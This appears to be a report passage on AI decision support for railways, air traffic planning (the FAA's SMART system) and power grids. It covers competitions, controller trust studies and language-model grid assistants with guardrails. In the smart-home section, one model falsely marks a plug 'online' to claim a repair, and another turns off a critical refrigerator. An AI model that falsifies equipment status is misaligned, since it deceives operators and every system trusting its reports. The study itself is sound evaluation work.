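SBB wanted to know whether learning agents could handle larger networks than conventional optimisation. With the company AIcrowd, it developed Flatland, a simulated railway on a grid of square cells that each hold at most one train. At every time step, a train can go forward, turn at a switch or stop. Trains break down at random for 20 to 50 steps. They cannot reverse, so two trains that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the run. Other trains soon pile up behind this deadlock.

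Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, report the contest that SBB, DB and the French railway SNCF sponsored. Entrants had eight hours to work through a series of ever larger networks. In simplified form, the score for one network with *n* trains was

$$s=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T_i}{T_{\max}}$$

where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the time that train *i* took to arrive and *T*<sub>max</sub> is the time limit, which also counted as the time of any train that never arrived. If every train arrived after a quarter of the time, the score was 0.75. The final result was the sum over all networks, so speed of calculation mattered too.

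| Entry | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Networks attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |

Netcetera's higher arrival rate is partly due to the fact that it never reached the largest networks.

The winning program ranked the trains by priority, found the fastest path for the first, and then found a path for each later train that avoided the paths already planned. Next, it repeatedly replanned a few trains at a time and kept the new paths if the total travel time fell. When a train broke down, the program replanned only the trains due to use the same switches and crossings after it. The simplest version scored 282.6, so planning would have won comfortably without the refinements.

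Planning had two advantages in this contest. One program could work out the movements of all the trains together, while each learning agent chose for its own train using information about the track nearby. The rules also allowed ten minutes for the first plan and ten seconds for each step, which was enough for a thorough search. Learning agents had trouble finding out which decisions mattered, because most cells offer no real choice and a wrong turn at a switch may not cause a deadlock until much later. The best learning entries needed extra mechanisms to keep trains off a crowded network. JBR_HSE, for instance, initially released a train only if a separate model estimated that it had at least a 92% chance of arriving.

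Reinforcement learning won the grid competition that year. One likely reason for the difference is that a train planner can calculate the result of a path almost exactly until something breaks down, and can guarantee that no two planned paths collide.

### Learning agents in 2026

Six years later, learning agents have become much better at avoiding deadlocks. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from SBB, split the task between two learned policies. One decides when a train may enter the network, and the other chooses its route and any stops once it is moving. A single policy had learned little about departures, because each train departs only once but makes many routing decisions. The researchers trained both policies to imitate the successful runs of a search program, so learning again depended on planning.

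The researchers tested the system on five levels with 7 to 80 trains, running each level 50 times. In the hardest test, about half of the 80 trains arrived, nearly twice as many as with other methods, and no more than 5% ended in deadlock. Many of the remaining trains never set out because the first policy held them back until too little time was left. With 7 or 10 trains, the 2020 winner's planning method brought the most trains to their destinations.

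The figure of one half is not comparable with the 98.6% of 2020. The older methods, including the 2020 winner's, also did much worse in the 2026 tests than in their original papers. Every train in these tests ran at the same full speed, which shortened the runs and put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when Castagna and colleagues simulated mixed speeds. The result therefore shows that learned agents can beat this planner in very dense traffic at uniform speed, but not that they would have won in 2020. The researchers list mixed speeds as future work.

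Flatland is much simpler than a real railway. SBB runs more than 10,000 trains a day, while the largest map in the 2026 tests had about a thousand cells and five cities. Simulated trains stop instantly and exchange information perfectly. They carry no passengers, so holding one back does little harm. The 2026 experiment left out shortages of crews and vehicles and treated punctuality as less important than arriving at all. No dispatcher took part in either that experiment or the 2020 contest, so neither tested whether a person could understand or correct the agents' plans.

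### What the interlocking can and cannot prevent

If ADA-PMB recommended sending two trains onto the same single track from opposite ends, and both the dispatcher and the signaller agreed, the interlocking would still hold the second train at a red signal. As long as the interlocking works and has correct data, a bad proposal should cause a delay rather than a collision.

But delay can also be dangerous. The interlocking classes a train standing in a tunnel as safe, but there may be hundreds of people on board, and on a hot day, perhaps without power for ventilation, they could become ill or try to get out. In March 2018, passengers climbed down from trains stranded in icy weather near Lewisham, in south-east London, onto tracks where the electric rail was still live. Dispatching software did not cause this, but a plan that holds trains between stations could lead to the same situation.

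A plan that delays three trains and then brings them in together, or changes a platform at the last minute, may send a crowd down a narrow staircase. An interlocking detects trains but has no information about people, and an optimiser that minimises only delay will not account for the danger. A dispatcher who can see the station on camera may notice it.

Many interlockings also do not check whether a train is suitable for its route. They can let an electric train onto a line without overhead wires, or a tall freight load onto a line with a low bridge. Planning software can exclude such routes, but safety then depends on the accuracy of its data, as it did with the speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines. Interlockings do not prevent gridlock either. Two trains can each block the track the other needs, with every signal correctly at red, until one of them backs out.

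Designers can make the software account for some of these dangers. They could weight a minute of delay in a tunnel much more heavily than a minute at a platform, or forbid a train to enter the tunnel until a platform beyond it is free. Either measure would make some trains later, because the tunnel would be empty more often. Software that only minimises delay would therefore follow such a rule only by chance, if at all, unless someone programmed it to.

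## Machine advice for air traffic controllers and the FAA's SMART system

Air traffic controllers have no interlocking to block a dangerous instruction, so machine advice helps only if they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. The best-known series of experiments tested whether controllers accept advice, which is easier to measure than their ability to catch errors.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI system called SMART in September 2026 to advise planners on routes and departure times. This task is less urgent than keeping aircraft apart, which remains the controllers' responsibility.

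### Advice copied from the controller's own solutions

A controller can resolve most conflicts in several ways, for example by turning either aircraft left or right. Software may suggest a safe solution that a particular controller would never have chosen. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) examined whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own way of solving conflicts. The paper calls this match strategic conformance.

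The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts in a simulator without help. The controllers later faced the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated assistant. Some of its advice was the controller's own earlier solution, either copied exactly or averaged over several attempts. Other advice was a colleague's different but acceptable solution. Controllers could accept the advice or reject it and find another solution.

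*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes an experiment with sixteen professional controllers. They accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own earlier solutions. They still rejected matching advice in 25% of cases. They had considered these solutions good enough to use shortly before, so the quality of the advice alone cannot explain the rejections.

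### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason in a follow-up with 14 Swedish participants. Nine were trainees just starting on-the-job training, and five were experienced controllers. In the first week, each participant solved the same conflict four times, with other traffic scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. The conflict involved two aircraft crossing at right angles, and participants could change only their direction and speed. The researchers prepared personal advice for each participant in the second week, and the participants worked with it in the third.

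One possible explanation was that controllers are inconsistent. Ten of the 14 participants solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one definition of "the same way", but whether a participant counted as consistent depended on the definition. Seven participants always produced a result in which aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked for their preferred solution, nobody mentioned this one, and four participants described the opposite. An assistant meant to copy a controller's style may therefore copy the wrong feature, and asking the controller may not reveal the mistake.

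Another possibility was prejudice against machines. The experienced controllers received the same kinds of advice, labelled as coming from either a controller or automation. They rated the "human" advice as somewhat safer and closer to their own solutions. But they accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the label could have had little effect on their decisions. Two of six respondents admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

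The trainees were more selective, accepting 14 of 18 matching suggestions and 12 of 18 others. This difference of two suggestions is far too small to be statistically significant, as *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also concludes. The original finding may still be correct, but the follow-up gives it little support.

The trainees also tested two displays, both marking the headings that would lead to a conflict. The simpler display marked them only for the aircraft's current speed, while the fuller one covered every available speed at once. Trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but thought it made the reasons for the advice easier to understand. They did not accept more advice with it, and their median response time to advice that did not match their style was 13.3 seconds, compared with 10.2 seconds with the simpler display. Westin and colleagues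 point out that both displays showed which manoeuvres were possible, but neither explained why the assistant recommended a particular one.

Later European trials used machine learning to personalise advice for 36 working controllers in two countries. Controllers again responded better to advice that matched their own preferences, and the distance it left between aircraft was particularly important. A controller who likes a wide margin may reject an efficient solution that only just meets the minimum. This preference would be fairly easy to build into an assistant, because the controller could set the margin.

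Personalised advice has drawbacks in a control room. Controllers hand sectors over to one another, and the colleague taking over has to understand the plan already under way. An assistant that imitates a controller may also repeat that controller's mistakes. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with closely matched advice and gradually offering better solutions as trust grows. That could make a new tool easier to introduce, but it would also teach controllers to accept advice they would once have questioned.

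### How many errors would a controller catch?

Suppose that advice is wrong with probability *p*, and that the controller catches a fraction *c* of the wrong advice. The probability that an error gets through is

$$p\,(1-c)$$

If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the controller catches 90% of the errors, one error in 10,000 cases goes uncaught. This result depends on the controller checking independently, using other information and taking the same care whether or not the software has made a suggestion. The table shows what happens when the checking is no longer independent. All the figures are invented.

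| Situation | Advice is wrong | Controller catches | Uncaught errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Half the errors come from data that also misleads the controller | 1 in 1,000 | 90% of one half, none of the other | 5.5 |
| Controller has come to rely on the advice | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 7 |
| Better advice, same reliance | 1 in 5,000 | 30% | 1.4 |

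In the last row, the software makes a fifth as many errors as in the first, but the controller's greater reliance on it lets more of them through, which cancels out the improvement. A controller who receives 100 suggestions per shift would see a wrong one about every ten shifts at the higher error rate and every fifty at the lower one. After checking thousands of correct suggestions, the controller has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

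The second row can apply even to a very careful controller. If the radar gives a wrong height for an aircraft, the software and the controller both work from that wrong height. The signallers' check on the Cambrian lines failed for a similar reason.

Rejecting correct advice can also cause errors, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a controller's own solutions are wrong once in 500 cases and the controller rejects a quarter of the correct advice, roughly the share of matching advice that controllers rejected in the original experiment. These rejections alone would add about five errors per 10,000 cases. If the software is more reliable than the controller, questioning all of its advice can therefore do more harm than accepting all of it. Few of these errors would lead to a collision, because the controller can often correct a bad instruction before the aircraft get close.

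An organisation needs to know *c* before it can rely on human checking, but errors in normal operation are too rare to reveal much about it. The organisation could insert wrong advice into simulator sessions and count how often controllers notice. A realistic test needs long stretches of correct advice between the errors, because frequent errors would make controllers more alert. The experiments by Westin and colleagues cannot be used to estimate *c*. In the follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so the experienced controllers took no risk by accepting nearly all of it.

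### Do people and AI perform better together?

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together comes from outside air traffic control. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination performed better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

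People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as one would expect if people sometimes overrule good advice. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as controllers do. Explaining the AI's answers made no clear difference, which fits the small effect of the fuller display on Swedish trainees.

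These results give reason to doubt that a human check will always improve on a good machine, but they don't show that controllers should hand decisions to software. Many of the experiments used short tasks that had little in common with a controller's work, and an average over 106 experiments can hide large differences. Where a controller must remain responsible, AI can't work alone, so the useful comparison is between controllers with and without advice. In the experiments, people with AI usually outperformed people without it.

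Evidence from everyday use has since begun to appear in medicine. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists and AI together did better than AI alone. The results suggest that AI can help in control rooms by directing people's attention to the difficult cases, which may work better than asking them to approve every answer.

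### What SMART predicts and proposes

The FAA regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a cloud-based "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. The software combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic flows. It then recommends routes and departure times, and updates its predictions and recommendations during the day.

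The "conflicts" that the FAA says SMART identifies are problems in the plan, such as more flights heading for an airport in a given hour than it can handle. Controllers use the same word for two aircraft that are about to come too close. SMART deals with the planning problems, ideally before the aircraft leave the gate.

On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded the software company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth $875 million, as Pope (2026) reported in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*. The contract covers SMART and a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technical system of the FAA's national command centre. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), staff often have to gather weather and capacity data from many screens and spreadsheets. The agency wants the new systems to show likely delays days, weeks or months ahead.

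### Who acts on the recommendations

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how SMART's recommendations pass through several groups of people. Specialists in Washington analyse the software's output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to air traffic control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers then handle the resulting traffic and keep the aircraft apart.

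Three groups can therefore stop a bad recommendation before it affects traffic. If each independently caught 90% of errors, one error in 1,000 would pass all three. But the groups may miss the same errors, because they all start from SMART's forecasts and each may assume that another has already checked them. Local managers are probably the most valuable check because they may know things the software does not, such as that a controller has just gone home ill. They can use that knowledge only if they have time to review the recommendation and feel free to refuse it.

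Limiting SMART to planning and leaving controllers to keep aircraft apart rules out the most direct danger, which is software giving two aircraft instructions that bring them together. Planning can still affect safety through controllers' workload. Suppose a team can comfortably handle 15 aircraft in its sector. SMART expects 10 at a certain time and recommends sending 4 more through to avoid a storm. If the forecast is wrong and 14 are already there, the controllers will have 18. They can refuse traffic or ask for help, but only if they recognise the problem early enough. Better forecasts could also prevent such overloads, which is one of the safety arguments for SMART.

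### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA first used SMART on 21 September 2026, 13 weeks after announcing the contract, in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had said that a 90-day test would come before any wider use. On 10 November, 50 days into the test, the agency announced that it was expanding the system to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports.

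According to early FAA figures reported by Ryan, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel, for a total saving of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day on average, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand a day. The FAA was evidently using the tool cautiously, which is reassuring for safety but leaves little evidence about how it would perform with heavy use.

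The figures also don't show whether SMART reduced delays overall. A shorter route for one flight can add traffic to a busy sector and delay other flights. Planners might have found some of the same routes without SMART. A better evaluation would compare delays across the whole region on similar days with and without the recommendations, and count how many recommendations people refused and why. This wouldn't measure safety directly, because serious losses of separation are too rare to compare over a few weeks. The FAA could instead track how often sectors exceeded their planned traffic.

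### The airlines and the choice of flights

Airlines publicly support the programme. In the FAA's June announcement, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were working closely with the agency. They were less comfortable in private, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. After about three months of nearly weekly meetings, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out or needed to train their staff. They also feared the FAA would use SMART to cancel or reschedule flights to relieve bottlenecks. Their worries eased when officials said the tool would have a limited role at first.

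Which flights the FAA moves matters as much to airlines as the order of trains does to railway companies. Suppose two flights need the same arrival slot and one must wait 15 minutes. The flight scheduled first carries 60 passengers, and the other carries 180. If the FAA follows the schedule, the larger aircraft waits and passengers lose 2,700 minutes in total. If it minimises passengers' delay, the smaller aircraft waits and they lose 900. The second rule saves time overall, but it would repeatedly delay an airline that flies mostly small aircraft.

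US traffic managers have traditionally assigned scarce arrival slots largely in schedule order, and airlines can then swap their own flights between the slots they receive. This lets an airline protect a flight with many connecting passengers without explaining why. The FAA's fact sheet says that SMART will help the agency and airlines "agree on the most efficient routes and departure times", but it gives no rule for cases where they disagree or where efficiency for one airline delays another. Publishing such a rule would let airlines check whether the software treats them equally. Deutsche Bahn has disclosed the objective of its dispatching software to the German regulator for this purpose.

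### Objections to the timetable

The FAA argues for moving quickly on the grounds that better information leads to better decisions and that people remain in control. Bedford expects SMART to be "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy is more modest, calling it essentially "dumb AI" and stressing that controllers are in charge. The head of Air Space Intelligence calls the technology commercially proven because airlines already use it. That experience is relevant, but an airline planning its own flights does not have to balance traffic across the whole country.

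Congressional critics object mainly to the lack of published testing. In a letter of 9 October, released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They asked whether the agency had completed its usual safety risk assessment, how the software performed in severe weather or with degraded data, and what would count as success in the 90-day test. They also asked whether the government had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal guidance applies that label to AI in traffic control systems, and requires high-impact systems to have testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training.

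The letter's signatories had also heard that some frontline safety workers learned about SMART only days before its launch, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and met its duties to negotiate with employees' representatives. They warned that overworked staff are prone to automation bias, and asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it. Being able to override matters because a controller may be the first to see that a plan is no longer working.

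Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district adjoins Washington, called for SMART's suspension on launch day. By 2 October, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still helped to lead the letter a week later. Democrats on the House transportation committee also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Other critics said that SMART would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

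The national expansion prompted a second letter on 24 November, in which two dozen House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and gave it until 30 November to reply. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

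The critics' complaint about the timetable is well founded. The FAA announced a 90-day test, then expanded the system before the test ended, without publishing the results that justified the change. The claim that the system is "largely untested" is harder for outsiders to judge, because the agency may have done tests that it has not released. The argument that controllers remain in charge addresses the fear of software directing aircraft, but not the questions about bad forecasts, training and workload.

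In their November letter, the lawmakers also cited a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, which lasted nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. A telecommunications failure caused the halt, and the lawmakers did not present it as a fault in SMART. They asked what backup would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. For now, planners can return to the tools they used before September. That will become harder as SMART takes over the command centre and staff lose practice with the old methods, so the FAA would need to rehearse planning without SMART while staff still remember how.

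## Language-model assistants for grid operators

Unlike GridOptions, newer assistants accept questions in ordinary language. When an operator types "what if this line trips?", a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns the question into commands for a conventional power-flow program. That program calculates how power would flow through the grid, and the language model drafts a reply from the results.

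Most of these assistants are research prototypes from 2025 and 2026. In tests, strong models usually choose the right commands. Some of their errors are hard to notice because the reply contains correct numbers for a slightly different question.

### Why a separate program does the physics

A language model generates text that is likely to follow from its input, so it can write down plausible line flows without solving the equations behind them. Adding up the power at each substation exposes this. If *G* is the generation there, *D* the demand and *F<sub>l</sub>* the flow leaving on line *l*, the mismatch is

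$$r=\left|\,G-D-\sum_{l}F_{l}\,\right|$$

and it should be zero. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports large mismatches for models that had to produce the flows themselves. When a model called a conventional solver instead, the average mismatch was below one watt. This check confirms only that the numbers came from a solver. If the model had asked about the wrong line, the flows would have balanced just as well.

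*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE, the French transmission system operator, is connecting language models to its own simulator. The software gives the model 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network, calculating flows and testing outages. It keeps the network in memory between commands because engineers change and retest the same grid many times during a study. It also filters long results, which would otherwise exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. In preliminary tests, the assistant completed an N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on RTE grids of realistic size. The paper gives no success rates, which Picault and Goubet plan to measure later.

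### One request from question to reply

Suppose an operator asks, "What if line 12 trips at 18:00?" The table follows the request through a typical assistant.

| Step | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The language model picks a tool and fills in the line and the hour | Wrong line, hour or type of study |
| Checking | Conventional software checks the tool's name, the format of the inputs and the operator's permissions | A valid request for the wrong line passes |
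| Grid data | The simulator loads the state of the grid at 18:00 | Missing measurements, outdated switch positions or rough assumptions |
| Calculation | The solver removes the line and works out the new flows | The solver finds no solution, or the method ignores the real danger |
| Summary | Software shortens the results | The filter drops something the operator needed |
| Reply | The language model drafts an answer | A misquoted number, a missing overload or an unjustified "secure" |
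| Reading | The operator decides what to do | The operator accepts an answer to a different question |

Errors in a grid model's data would affect any software that used the model. MISO's tools failed in 2003 because their model still included lines that had tripped. Language-model assistants add a newer source of error, because they have to interpret which line the operator means. On a conventional screen, operators select the line themselves, so they are less likely to study one line while believing they are studying another.

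The calculation can also be correct but unsuitable for the question. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a power-flow study describes steady conditions and cannot show whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance. A reply that no line exceeds its limit may therefore be true even if losing line 12 would start a dangerous oscillation.

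### A control-room assistant for the Greek grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) reports the most detailed test of a control-room assistant. The test connected language models to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulation with 46 lines that draws on real measurements. The model can use nine tools, three of which, including the simulation of a line outage, run only after the operator approves.

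A layer of conventional software between the model and the twin enforces four rules. Only listed tools may run, the model may take at most five steps per request, restricted tools need approval, and every number in the reply must come from the twin or the request. To enforce the last rule, the layer gives each result a label, such as "F1". The model writes the label in its draft, and the layer replaces it with the result's value, unit and time.

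The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each with Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small model. It completed 93.7% of the 590 runs, and no run broke any of the four rules. They then ran each task three times in three versions of the system.

| Result | Model with checks | Same model without checks | Keyword rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
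| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with fully supported numbers | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |

Relaxing any one check is probably less dangerous than the middle column suggests, because the version tested there also lacked the labels and summaries. When the researchers removed only the summaries and the check on the drafted reply, 93.2% of answers still had fully supported numbers.

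The language model compares less favorably in the last column. The keyword program could not handle the 12 tasks that needed several steps, but it completed 48 of the 50 simpler ones (96%), compared with 94% for the language model in the main test. However, the researchers generated the tasks from templates, and real operators would phrase their questions less predictably.

In 11 of its 32 clear failures, the language model used the wrong data or inputs, such as solar output instead of wind, or data for the neighbouring hour. The numbers in these replies were all genuine. Each reply named its source and time, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake. In three other runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. An operator who approved that without reading it closely would probably have seen a result that understated the risk.

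This test is weak evidence of how accurate the answers would be for the real Greek grid, because the twin divides total demand equally among its 20 points of consumption. If two towns really use 900 and 100 megawatts, the twin assigns 500 to each, and the flows on nearby lines will be wrong. No operators took part in the test, and a script gave the approvals. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with people, partly to test whether operators notice replies based on the wrong source.

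### Longer and harder engineering tasks

Leading models do very well on small, self-contained problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task, such as calculating fault currents and scheduling generation, and used a program to check each answer against the physics. On newly generated cases, the best agent solved all 41 perfectly. In one case, the marking program was wrong, and all three leading agents disagreed with its answer.

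Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, and one reported a fault current a thousand times too small. These scores matter to a grid company that must keep its data on its own computers, because it may have to use a smaller model.

Finding the worst combination of failures is harder. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double line outages while simulating only 80. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 on average. A simple rule, which tests pairs of heavily loaded lines first, found 52%, even though GPT-5.5 had the same ranking available as a tool. The benchmark uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that an unsafe grid is secure. An outage missing from a model's list is particularly hard for an operator to spot, because every item on the list may be correct.

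The wording of instructions can also distort the result. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four models performed three planning tasks well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed every outage for which the solver could find no workable state of the grid. Such cases often indicate a possible blackout. The models put cost ahead of workability because the instructions mentioned cost first, whereas a power engineer would have known that workability mattered more.

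*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could combine equipment records, hourly measurements and written reports. All the data were synthetic, and each question had a limit of 50 tool calls and five minutes. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, answered 85% and 89% of questions fully correctly in the two groups about single devices, but only 48.7% when it had to compare several devices.

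Kimi-K3 retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence for the comparisons but got 2.7% of them fully right, so finding the evidence was only part of the difficulty. Newer models will probably score higher on all these tests, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages.

### Why variation between runs matters

A conventional power-flow program normally gives the same answer for the same data and settings, but a language model may not, because most systems choose words partly at random and the company hosting the model may update it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on general question answering in which agents averaged 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of the same task. Inconsistent agents were more likely to fail.

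*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes, because different sequences of steps are harmless if they all lead to the right result. Models had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. Over ten runs with identical input, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 nine times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seven times. Haiku failed mainly because it could not operate the simulator. An operator would probably notice that kind of failure, which makes it less dangerous than a finished report with the wrong conclusion.

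Ten successes are still weak evidence. If *n* independent runs all succeed, the lowest success rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

If a system succeeds in all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The rules in the Greek assistant held in all 1,416 runs with four models, which raises this lower bound to 99.8%. The rules could still be broken once in about 470 requests, or once every two or three days in a control room that makes 200 requests a day. Reviewers can also inspect the code that enforces the rules, which provides evidence that testing cannot, but they cannot inspect a language model's choice of line in the same way.

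Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would help if the errors were independent. With a 90% success rate per run, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But if the operator's wording leads the model to confuse two data sources, all three runs may give the same wrong answer. Reducing the randomness of the model's output has a similar limit, since a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

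*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, November 2026) put nine models in charge of a simulated home before, during and after a power cut, and found that they failed in varied ways. In the 405 runs with the original instructions, the two best models repaired more than 90% of faulty devices, while the weakest repaired 20%. One model turned off a refrigerator that the system had marked as critical. Another could not reconnect a plug, so it changed the plug's status to "online" and then treated that status as proof of the repair.

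The same study also tested instructions that an automated method had refined. With these instructions, one of the best models left more charge in the car battery but met only 62% of critical demand during the outage, down from 84%.

A home is much simpler than a transmission grid. The study also used a different scenario for each set of conditions, so the results do not measure variation between identical runs. They still suggest caution about permissions, because an assistant that can edit equipment status can mislead the operator and every other program that reads that status, much as the old display misled signallers on the Cambrian lines.

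### Reconstructing what the assistant did

After a wrong answer, investigators need to find the step that introduced the error. An expert told Wilden (2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*) that few utilities could trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how common the problem is.

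A record of the assistant's work needs more than the conversation. Meng and colleagues recommend keeping the source documents, the modelling assumptions, the exact data and solver settings, the failed runs, and the name of whoever approved each step. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, add that logs should reveal any tampering. The record should also include the language model's version, since a later version may respond differently.

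These records can establish what the system read and did, but establishing why it did so is harder. A model can write a convincing explanation afterwards, but Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such explanations from evidence that someone can test. RTE's software partly solves this problem by exporting a study as an ordinary program. An engineer can rerun it without the language model, check each assumption and see whether it produces the same numbers.

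### What utilities use today

Utilities already use AI widely, but mostly away from real-time control. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and it will review their policies. The commission was concerned about false outputs, cyberattacks and failures in unfamiliar conditions. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the lists should include many forecasting programs without language models.

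| Work | Examples | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and inspection | Con Edison uses AI for customer service and inspections; the New York Power Authority analyses drone images of vegetation | Waste time or leave a defect in place |
| Forecasting | Utilities predict demand and outages | Make operators prepare for the wrong conditions |
| Outage planning and grid studies | RTE is testing its assistant | Produce a bad plan, though engineers have time to check it |
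| Real-time advice | The Greek assistant, still a prototype | Lead an operator to act on a wrong reply within minutes |
| Real-time switching | None of these projects gives a language model this authority | Overload equipment or cut off customers |

Outage planning seems likely to bring language models closer to the control room. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, planned to test software that uses generative AI to search and summarise outage reports. Staff spend a lot of time reading these reports, and they can check a summary against the original. But if a summary left out a power line under maintenance, the next security study would be wrong.

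### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand AI's risks, use it only with good reason, test and govern it continuously, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They prefer sending data out to an AI system over giving it lasting access to the control network.

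The principles are voluntary, and it is hard to tell under them when an assistant is making a safety decision. The Greek assistant cannot switch a line, so it makes no safety decision in the narrow sense. But if it reports that the grid meets the N-1 criterion and an operator relies on that without checking, its reply has largely determined the decision.

NERC, the North American reliability body, makes human operators responsible for real-time decisions. Its standards require these operators to hold a NERC certificate, whatever software they use. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations likewise treats the software as support for operators. Neither the standards nor the paper specifies how many wrong answers an assistant can give before its drawbacks outweigh its benefits to a utility.

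### Are these assistants worth having?

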